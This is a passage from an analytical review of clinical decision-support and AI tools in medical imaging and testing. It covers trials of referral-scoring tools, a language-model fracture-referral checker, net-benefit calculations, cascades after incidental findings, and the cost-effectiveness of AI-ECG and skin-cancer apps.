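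The other three hospitals used a fixed list of more than 1,300 reasons, which doctors had to scroll through in a small window. The list lacked some common reasons, such as a check after an operation. The researchers added some of these, but the tool had no scores for them. It also had no scores for following up cancer patients until a group of local experts wrote some. Kroencke and colleagues report that 48% of nearly 129,000 valid requests from these hospitals received no score. Kröncke and Wollny report a lower share, a third of nearly 190,000.

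The trial could use a scored request only if the researchers could tell which department had sent it. The tool's records contained the score and the hospital's radiology records contained the department, but at first the two had no shared identification number. The researchers therefore matched requests by age, sex, hospital, reason and scan. This fails when two departments each request the same scan for a 70-year-old man with the same complaint, and about 30% of the data from before the scores went live was lost. Matching by time didn't work either, because the two systems recorded different moments. A shared number became available later, but it did not work for requests that included several scans.

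These losses probably did not cause the null result, because they affected both groups in much the same way. They do mean that MIDAS measured the effect only on requests that the guidelines cover, so the effect on all imaging was probably even smaller.

Kröncke and Wollny conclude that the study had no fundamental weaknesses and that university hospitals should not adopt the tool in its current form. The committee that oversees the fund also declines to recommend the tool, but says in *Beschluss des Innovationsausschusses beim Gemeinsamen Bundesausschuss* (Innovationsausschuss beim G-BA, 2025) that the difficulties in putting it into practice limit what the results can show. Both positions are reasonable, since the trial is good evidence against installing this tool in this way but weaker evidence about a version that could score most requests without a long list.

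### Tools introduced while requests were already changing

A request can also be too vague for the radiologist to answer properly. In *Association between radiological CDSS availability and quality of imaging referrals*, Tay, Hou and colleagues (2026) graded 1,349 requests for neck and lower-back X-rays from the emergency department of Singapore's largest acute hospital. A good request gives the clinical findings, the suspected diagnosis and the question the X-ray should answer. No request received the top grade, and in every period about three-quarters or more received the lowest, "deficient". Doctors usually described the findings but left out the suspected diagnosis and the question.

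During 2025, the hospital gave 23 doctors access to a rule-based tool, while 17 others continued as usual.

| Deficient requests | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors with the tool | 296 of 363 (81.5%) | 293 of 392 (74.7%) | −6.8 points |
| Doctors without it | 195 of 241 (80.9%) | 266 of 353 (75.4%) | −5.6 points |

Doctors without the tool improved almost as much as doctors with it, and the difference between the two changes could easily be due to chance (P = 0.70). Without that comparison, the tool would have appeared to work, because the improvement among doctors who had it was statistically significant (P = 0.03). The study was small, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

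The tool had little chance of working. It was separate from the ordering system, so a doctor who wrote a careful description in the tool had to write it again in the request that the researchers graded. Only 11 of the 23 doctors said they had used it. Doctors could skip the diagnosis box or fill it with a full stop, and the researchers found multiple entries with no clinical information. The tool also did not check whether the answers made sense together, so a doctor could type "cervicogenic headache" (a headache that starts in the neck), select "trauma" as the reason, and be told that the X-ray was indicated.

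Only one of the 388 neck X-rays had a positive finding. A normal X-ray can still be useful for ruling out a fracture, but with so few positive findings, the hospital might gain more from asking which patients need an X-ray than from getting better descriptions.

*Implementation of Electronic Clinical Decision Support for Radiology Referrals* (Di Muzio, Salaran and colleagues, 2026) reports that emergency CT use at the Alfred Hospital in Melbourne fell before a rule-based tool went live in March 2024, but did not fall further in a sustained way afterwards. CT use had risen from 32 scans per 100 emergency visits in 2019 to 44 in 2023. In September 2023, the hospital began meetings and training to prepare staff for the tool, and the rate fell to 40 before the launch.

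Di Muzio and colleagues suggest that education and a change in attitudes mattered more than the software. The timing fits that explanation, but the study had no comparison group, and an unusually high rate might have fallen anyway. If the researchers had compared only 2023 with the period after launch, they could easily have credited the tool with a 9% reduction.

### A language model that checks fracture referrals

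A language model could remove one of the obstacles in MIDAS, because it does not need doctors to choose from a fixed list. *Evaluation of an AI-Assisted Virtual Fracture Clinic System* (Ooi, 2026) describes a system at Imperial College Healthcare, a group of NHS hospitals in London. The system uses an OpenAI model to check referrals to a virtual fracture clinic, where specialist staff review a patient's notes and scans without the patient present. These staff therefore depend heavily on what the emergency department sends.

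The model compares each referral with the clinic's written criteria. For example, it checks whether the referrer has requested an MRI for certain knee injuries, and whether someone has assessed a patient with an immobilised leg for blood clot risk. If something is missing, the system alerts the referrer, who can correct the referral before it reaches the clinic. Clinic staff still review every referral that goes through.

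Between December 2025 and March 2026, the system processed 1,201 referrals and flagged 300.

| Problem (a referral could have more than one) | Referrals |
|---|---|
| Required scan not requested | 167 |
| No record of a blood clot assessment | 70 |
| Too little clinical information | 65 |
| Wrong clinic | 18 |

After one round of feedback, referrers amended 282 of the 300, which was every referral that could be corrected. The other 18 had gone to the wrong clinic and needed redirecting. Doctors in MIDAS, by contrast, rarely changed a red request. Part of the reason may be that amending a referral in London meant adding something the clinic needed, while changing a red request in Germany meant giving up a scan the doctor had already chosen.

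The evaluation cannot show that the system improved care, because every referral went through it. Without the system, clinic staff might have spotted most of the same omissions and phoned the referrer. If they would have caught 150 of the 167 missing scans, the system brought those 150 forward and added 17. If they would have caught only 50, it added 117. Ooi's figures fit both cases equally well. Ooi did not measure how long patients waited for scans or treatment, how many had to return to hospital, or how many developed clots.

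The figures also depend on how the model classified the referrals. Ooi does not report clinicians checking whether the 300 flags were right or whether the 901 referrals that passed were complete. A doctor may also amend a referral so that it passes without changing the patient's care, for example by writing that the clot assessment was done when it was not.

The system's most common request was for more imaging: 121 MRI scans, 23 CT scans and 21 ultrasounds, or about 14 scans per 100 referrals. A hospital that installs a referral checker to save staff time may therefore need more scanner time. The extra scanning could be worthwhile if the patients need the scans anyway, since the nurses who run the clinic cannot order them.

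A randomised trial would not be hard to design. The hospital could give feedback to half of the referring doctors and run the checker silently on the others' referrals. Researchers could then compare how many scans patients had, how long they waited for treatment and how often the clinic had to call them back.

### What a fall in requests can hide

Hospitals often judge these tools by whether inappropriate requests fall, but the same fall can affect patients very differently. Suppose doctors request 1,000 scans, of which 80 score red, and 4 of those 80 would change the patient's treatment. The table shows four ways a tool could halve the number of red requests.

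| What doctors do with 40 of the red requests | Red requests left | Scans performed | Important findings missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel 40 that would have found nothing | 40 | 960 | 0 |
| Cancel 40 at random | 40 | 960 | 2 |
| Choose a different reason for the same scan | 40 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Switch to a scan with a better score | 40 | 1,000 | Depends on the new scan |

Only the first is clearly a success. In the second, two patients missed a scan they needed because of the score. This can happen because the rating is for a typical patient with a given complaint. A doctor may know that a patient with an ordinary headache had cancer last year, but the lookup doesn't account for the cancer unless the doctor can find a reason on the list that includes it.

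In the third, doctors have learned which words earn a passing score. Changing the wording can be honest. A doctor who first chose "headache" because it was at the top of the list may correct it to "thunderclap headache" after a pop-up, and the new score is then correct. Honest corrections and gaming look identical in the records, so researchers would have to compare the stated reason with the patient's notes to tell them apart.

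Neither the American nor the German tool blocked any scans, so their trials provide little evidence of how often blocking would cause harm. A hospital that let through only green and yellow requests would also have to decide what to do with unscored requests. In MIDAS, that could have meant stopping up to half of all valid requests.

Following the guidelines more closely can also increase testing. *Impact of Clinical Decision Support on Radiography for Acute Ankle Injuries* describes a randomised trial at an American urgent care centre. The trial tested a tool based on the Ottawa Ankle Rules, a short list of signs for deciding who needs an X-ray. Clinicians with the tool followed the rules more often but also ordered more ankle X-rays. The tool may have prompted X-rays that patients needed and would not otherwise have had, or clinicians may have become quicker to record a sign that justified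 one.

A higher yield does not prove that a tool helps patients either. In Melbourne, the share of CT scans for blood clots in the lungs that found one rose from 11.6% to 12.9% with the tool, while the number of these scans fell. That is a good result only if the patients who were not scanned had no clots. To find out, researchers need to follow the patients whose doctors changed or cancelled a request. The MIDAS researchers could not do this because they had agreed not to collect anything that would identify a patient or a doctor.

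## Deciding whether the extra tests are worthwhile

A tool that adds tests can help some patients, such as Anna Berg, and harm others, such as her neighbour, whose unneeded echocardiogram led to a CT scan. Each scan also takes a slot that another patient could have used. Even a correct diagnosis can do harm if it is an overdiagnosis, because the patient then gets treatment that has side effects and no benefit.

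The total number of tests does not separate these cases, but other measurements can help.

| Measurement | Sign that the extra tests help | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Yield of the extra tests | Many find the disease | Whether the disease would have caused harm |
| Extra tests per extra diagnosis | A low number | Later tests on the same patient |
| Treatment started | More patients begin a treatment that works | Patients who soon stop taking it |
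| Complications | Few injuries from tests or treatment | Worry and lost time |
| Waiting times for other patients | No increase | Patients who gave up waiting |
| Total cost | Low for the health gained | Costs that patients pay themselves |

### Weighing false alarms against disease found

Net benefit combines true and false alarms in one number. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, explain how to calculate it:

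Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

TP is the number of true positives, FP the number of false positives and n the number of patients. The threshold p is the lowest probability of disease at which a test is worth doing. A doctor who would perform up to 10 prostate biopsies to find one dangerous cancer has a p of 10%. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, so this doctor considers missing a cancer nine times as bad as doing an unnecessary biopsy.

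The right threshold p depends on how unpleasant or risky the test is and how much treatment helps. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a drug that causes a serious side effect in 1% of patients. If the drug prevents a tenth of heart attacks, and a heart attack is as bad as the side effect, only patients with at least a 10% risk of a heart attack should take it. If it prevents a fifth, the threshold falls to 5%.

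In the earlier example of 10,000 patients, 2% of whom had weak hearts, the tool produced 145 true alerts and 1,068 false ones. The table shows its net benefit if doctors scan every flagged patient, a random half of them, or a well-chosen half that includes 116 of the 145 patients with weak hearts.

| p | Scan all 1,213 | Scan a random half | Scan a well-chosen half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +0.0089 | +0.0044 | +0.0090 |
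| 10% | +0.0026 | +0.0013 | +0.0061 |
| 15% | −0.0043 | −0.0022 | +0.0029 |

A net benefit of 0.0089 is equivalent to finding 89 weak hearts among the 10,000 patients with no unnecessary scans. If doctors scan every flagged patient, net benefit reaches zero when p equals the tool's positive predictive value, 12%.

The standard formula assumes that doctors act on every alert, but Bollmann and colleagues note that about half of the flagged patients in the American and Taiwanese ECG trials had no further investigation. If doctors choose half of the flagged patients at random, the net benefit or net harm is halved. If they choose well, the net benefit can be greater than if they followed every alert.

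The formula also compares the tool with testing nobody, but doctors without the tool would have tested some of these patients anyway. *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models* assessed models meant to improve end-of-life care. Once the researchers accounted for what clinicians already did, only two models could add value at a manageable number of alerts.

A trial with a comparison group avoids this problem, because researchers can apply the formula to the extra tests alone. Net benefit is positive if their yield is higher than p. In EAGLE, about 43% of the extra scans in flagged patients found an ejection fraction of 50% or less, and few doctors would demand a probability that high before ordering a harmless ultrasound. In the Seoul CT trial, however, the extra nodules had led to no cancer diagnoses after about seven months.

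### Cascades after an unexpected finding

A test can also reveal something the doctor was not looking for. In *Cascades of Care After Incidental Findings in a US National Survey*, Ganguli, Simpkin and colleagues (2019) asked 376 American internists about the calls, visits, tests and treatments that follow such findings, which are together called a cascade. Almost all of the doctors had seen a cascade, more than three-quarters had seen one lead to an invasive test, and about half had seen one lead to a hospital stay.

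Cascades sometimes help, and 59% of the doctors had seen one uncover a cancer. But at least once a month, 31% saw cascades that found nothing important, while only 15% saw useful ones. Most doctors (87%) said a cascade had harmed a patient. The harm was usually psychological or financial, or came from the burden of treatment, but 16% of the doctors reported physical harm.

These are percentages of doctors, not of cascades, so they do not show how often an incidental finding leads to harm. Doctors may also remember the worst cases best, and fewer than half of those eligible responded. The survey did not ask about AI, but a tool that prompts more scans will presumably lead to more cascades.

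Doctors often had little guidance on when to stop testing. In their most recent cascade of follow-up tests, 53% knew of no relevant guideline, and 31% of those who investigated further did so partly because they feared being sued. Two-thirds thought it would help if test reports included evidence-based advice on the next step. A hospital that installs ECG alerts could therefore agree in advance what to do about common minor findings, such as a slightly wide aorta.

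Some researchers regard unexpected findings as an advantage of AI. *Artificial Intelligence–Driven Electrocardiogram Screening for Asymptomatic Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* reports that some people with apparent false alarms at a health check had other heart abnormalities. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application* acknowledges that older ECG screening often led to costly tests with no demonstrated benefit. It suggests that AI could make screening worthwhile by detecting more conditions, but this is true only if treating those conditions early helps, since otherwise detecting them just adds follow-up.

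### The Dutch skin-cancer app

In 2019, a Dutch health insurer offered 2.2 million adults free use of SkinVision, an app that assesses photographs of suspicious skin spots. *An artificial intelligence based app for skin cancer detection* (Smak Gregoor, Sangers and colleagues, 2023) compared a year of insurance claims from 18,960 users with those of 56,880 similar people who had not used it.

| | App users | Comparison group |
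|---|---|---|
| People with a claim for skin cancer or a precancerous spot | 6.0% | 4.6% |
| People with a claim for a mole or other benign growth | 5.9% | 1.7% |
| Biopsies and excisions by family doctors, per 1,000 people | 75 | 34 |
| Average cost of skin care per person | €65 | €43 |

For every extra person with a cancerous or precancerous spot, about three extra people had claims for something benign. The researchers estimated the cost per extra cancerous or precancerous spot at €2,567, including €1,843 spent on benign growths.

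The app may not have caused all of these differences. People choose to use such an app because they are worried about their skin, and someone with a changing mole might have seen a doctor anyway. Users whose photographs were all rated low risk still had twice as many claims for benign growths as their comparison group (3.5% against 1.7%). These users account for about a quarter of the excess claims, and false alarms from the app are unlikely to explain that share.

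Some of the extra cancers may not have mattered either. About a third of the additional claims for cancerous or precancerous spots were for precancerous ones, and Smak Gregoor and colleagues say early detection is less important for some of these. They had no data on the cancers' type or stage, so they could not tell how many were dangerous melanomas and how many were overdiagnosed.

*AI-based skin cancer detection*, a commentary on the study, points out that the app's cost per detection was similar to that of a full skin examination by a dermatologist. It suggests that users had more spots diagnosed because the app gave them better access to care. This is a reasonable defence of the app's cost, but the two methods could cost the same per detection even if both were finding harmless disease. A randomised trial was under way when the study appeared.

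### What the cost-effectiveness studies assume

Economists often measure health gains in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year in full health, and a year in poorer health counts as a fraction of one. American researchers commonly consider an intervention good value if it costs less than $100,000 per QALY gained.

By that standard, ECG screening for weak hearts looks worthwhile. *Cost Effectiveness of an Electrocardiographic Deep Learning Algorithm* (Tseng, Thao and colleagues, 2021) estimated that screening everyone once at age 65 would cost $43,351 per QALY. The result depended heavily on how quickly untreated disease progresses and on the cost of screening and later tests. Thao and colleagues used EAGLE's results and estimated $27,858 per QALY. In their model, the alerts added $386 in lifetime costs and 0.0139 QALYs (about five days in full health) per patient.

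Their main analysis assumes that everyone with a diagnosis gets treatment and that echocardiograms produce no incidental findings, which removes cascades from the calculation. It also assumes that the software costs $50 per ECG. Ahmed and colleagues estimate that doctors must screen 204 patients for each extra diagnosis, so the software would cost about $10,200 per diagnosis (204 × $50). The 2.3 extra scans per diagnosis in EAGLE would cost about $4,100. A hospital may therefore affect the result more by negotiating the software's price than by trying to limit scans.

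Some of Thao and colleagues' figures are also hard to reconcile. They report that patients with a weak heart gain about 0.047 QALYs each from the alerts. Their inputs imply that roughly 3.2% of patients have one, so the average gain should be about 0.0015 QALYs, not the reported 0.0139. This could be because the AI group in the model starts with slightly fewer people with weak hearts. A difference of one or two per 1,000 would be enough to explain the gap.

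A rough recalculation for 1,000 patients uses their extra cost of $614 for each of the 32 with a weak heart. For the others, it uses $68, which covers the software and one extra scan per 100 patients:

(32 × $614 + 968 × $68) ÷ (32 × 0.047) ≈ $57,000 per QALY

That is twice the published figure but still below $100,000. It also depends on the model's assumptions about treatment, which no trial of the alerts has tested.

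Whether an AI tool is cost-effective depends as much on the comparison group as on the tool. In *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of AI-Based 12-Lead Electrocardiogram Screening*, presented in November 2026, Lee, Kim and colleagues found that AI would save money at Korean health checks while slightly improving health. They assumed that 25% of these healthy adults currently have an echocardiogram and that the AI has a specificity of 99.4%. If 1% of 10,000 people have weak hearts, giving echocardiograms only to those the AI flags would cut the number from 2,500 to about 150.

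The number would be about 1,700 with the 83.6% specificity that Anumana's model had in four American health systems. Doctors would also have to stop scanning people whom the AI did not flag. In EAGLE, the scan rate among these patients stayed at about 17%.

Models of earlier diagnosis also need an assumption about when doctors would otherwise have found the disease. *Real world evidence methodology for economic evaluation of clinical AI* (2026) examines software that checks echocardiograms for another type of heart failure. The estimated savings depended mainly on hospital costs and on how many patients would otherwise be diagnosed only when they became acutely ill.

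### Who waits, and who gets the test

Cost per QALY can look good even if a hospital has no spare appointments. Suppose an ultrasound department performs 100 scans a week, has no spare capacity, and gets seven extra requests a week from ECG alerts. After six months, about 180 more people are waiting, and everyone waits almost two weeks longer.

That could still be a good trade if the flagged patients need the scans more. In EAGLE's alert group, 22.7% of scans in flagged patients showed an ejection fraction of 40% or less, compared with 1.3% of scans in unflagged patients. But doctors also order echocardiograms to check for faulty valves and other problems, so the unflagged patients may have needed their scans for a different reason. Researchers should measure how long unflagged patients wait for scans and what happens to them.

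Family doctors have limited capacity too. One quoted in *Risk prediction tools in multiple long-term conditions management* says that giving predictions to practices with no time to respond "just is another burden".

A cheap second test could reduce the demand for scans. In *Cost-effectiveness of N-terminal pro-B-type natriuretic peptide thresholds for echocardiography referral*, Png, Tahsina and colleagues compare ways of using a blood test to decide which British patients with suspected heart failure need a scan. If a similar test after an ECG alert correctly identified 90% of flagged patients with weak hearts and ruled out 70% of the others, doctors in the earlier example would order 451 scans instead of 1,213 and find 131 weak hearts instead of 145. At a p of 15%, net benefit would rise from −0.0043 to about +0.007. But the blood test might work less well in people without symptoms.

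Some patients can't attend a test they are offered, perhaps because they can't take time off work, pay for the scan or travel to the hospital. Suppose a tool flags 100 patients in each of two neighbourhoods, and 30 in each group have weak hearts. In the richer neighbourhood, 80% of the flagged patients attend their scan, compared with 50% in the poorer one.

| | Richer neighbourhood | Poorer neighbourhood |
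|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients | 100 | 100 |
| Patients scanned | 80 | 50 |
| Weak hearts found | 24 | 15 |
| Yield | 30% | 30% |

The tool's accuracy and the yield are the same in both neighbourhoods, but 15 people with weak hearts remain undiagnosed in the poorer one and 6 in the richer one. A hospital would notice this difference only if it counted, for each group, how many flagged patients were offered a scan, attended it and started treatment. Booking the scan before the patient leaves, as in the radioX trial, might narrow the gap.

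### Is an earlier diagnosis enough?

Researchers disagree about whether a trial must show that patients' health improves or only that the tool finds more disease. Those who think finding more disease is enough argue that other trials have already tested the treatment. Drug trials have shown that treating a weak heart delays heart failure and reduces deaths, so a tool that finds more weak hearts should help patients too. They also argue that requiring proof of better health for each new tool would delay useful ones.

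Such a trial might also be too large to run. In EAGLE, the alerts led to about 28 more diagnoses of an ejection fraction of 40% or less per 1,000 flagged patients. Under Thao and colleagues' assumptions, treatment would prevent heart failure within five years in about 12% of those 28, or three people. If 200 of the 1,000 would otherwise develop heart failure, the trial would have to distinguish 200 cases from 197. It would need roughly 230,000 flagged patients in each group, by the formula used for the AI Consult trial.

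The same calculation also supports the case against extra testing. The model flagged 6% of patients, so flagging 1,000 takes nearly 17,000 ECGs. If a hospital can expect at most three fewer cases of heart failure from those ECGs, fairly small harms from cascades of further testing, side effects and longer waits could cancel out the benefit. A trial that stops at diagnosis would not detect these harms.

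The people a tool finds may also differ from those in the drug trials. They may have milder disease, already take the drugs for another reason, or be too ill with something else to benefit. Better processes often fail to improve health. Across the 11 primary care studies that Naye and colleagues reviewed, AI improved workflow more consistently than it improved patients' health. Only two of the studies had safety outcomes specified in advance.

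How strongly a diagnosis shows that the extra tests were worthwhile should therefore depend on the disease. Finding an ejection fraction of 40% or less is fairly good evidence, because treatment works and an echocardiogram is safe. Finding one between 41% and 50% is weaker evidence, because the case for treatment is less firm. Small lung nodules and precancerous skin spots are weaker evidence still, because many of them will never cause harm.

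Even when diagnosis is a reasonable main outcome, researchers can use routine records to count hospital admissions, deaths, later tests and treatment among everyone they randomised. A trial the size of EAGLE could not prove a small benefit this way, but it could show whether patients started treatment and how many further tests they had.
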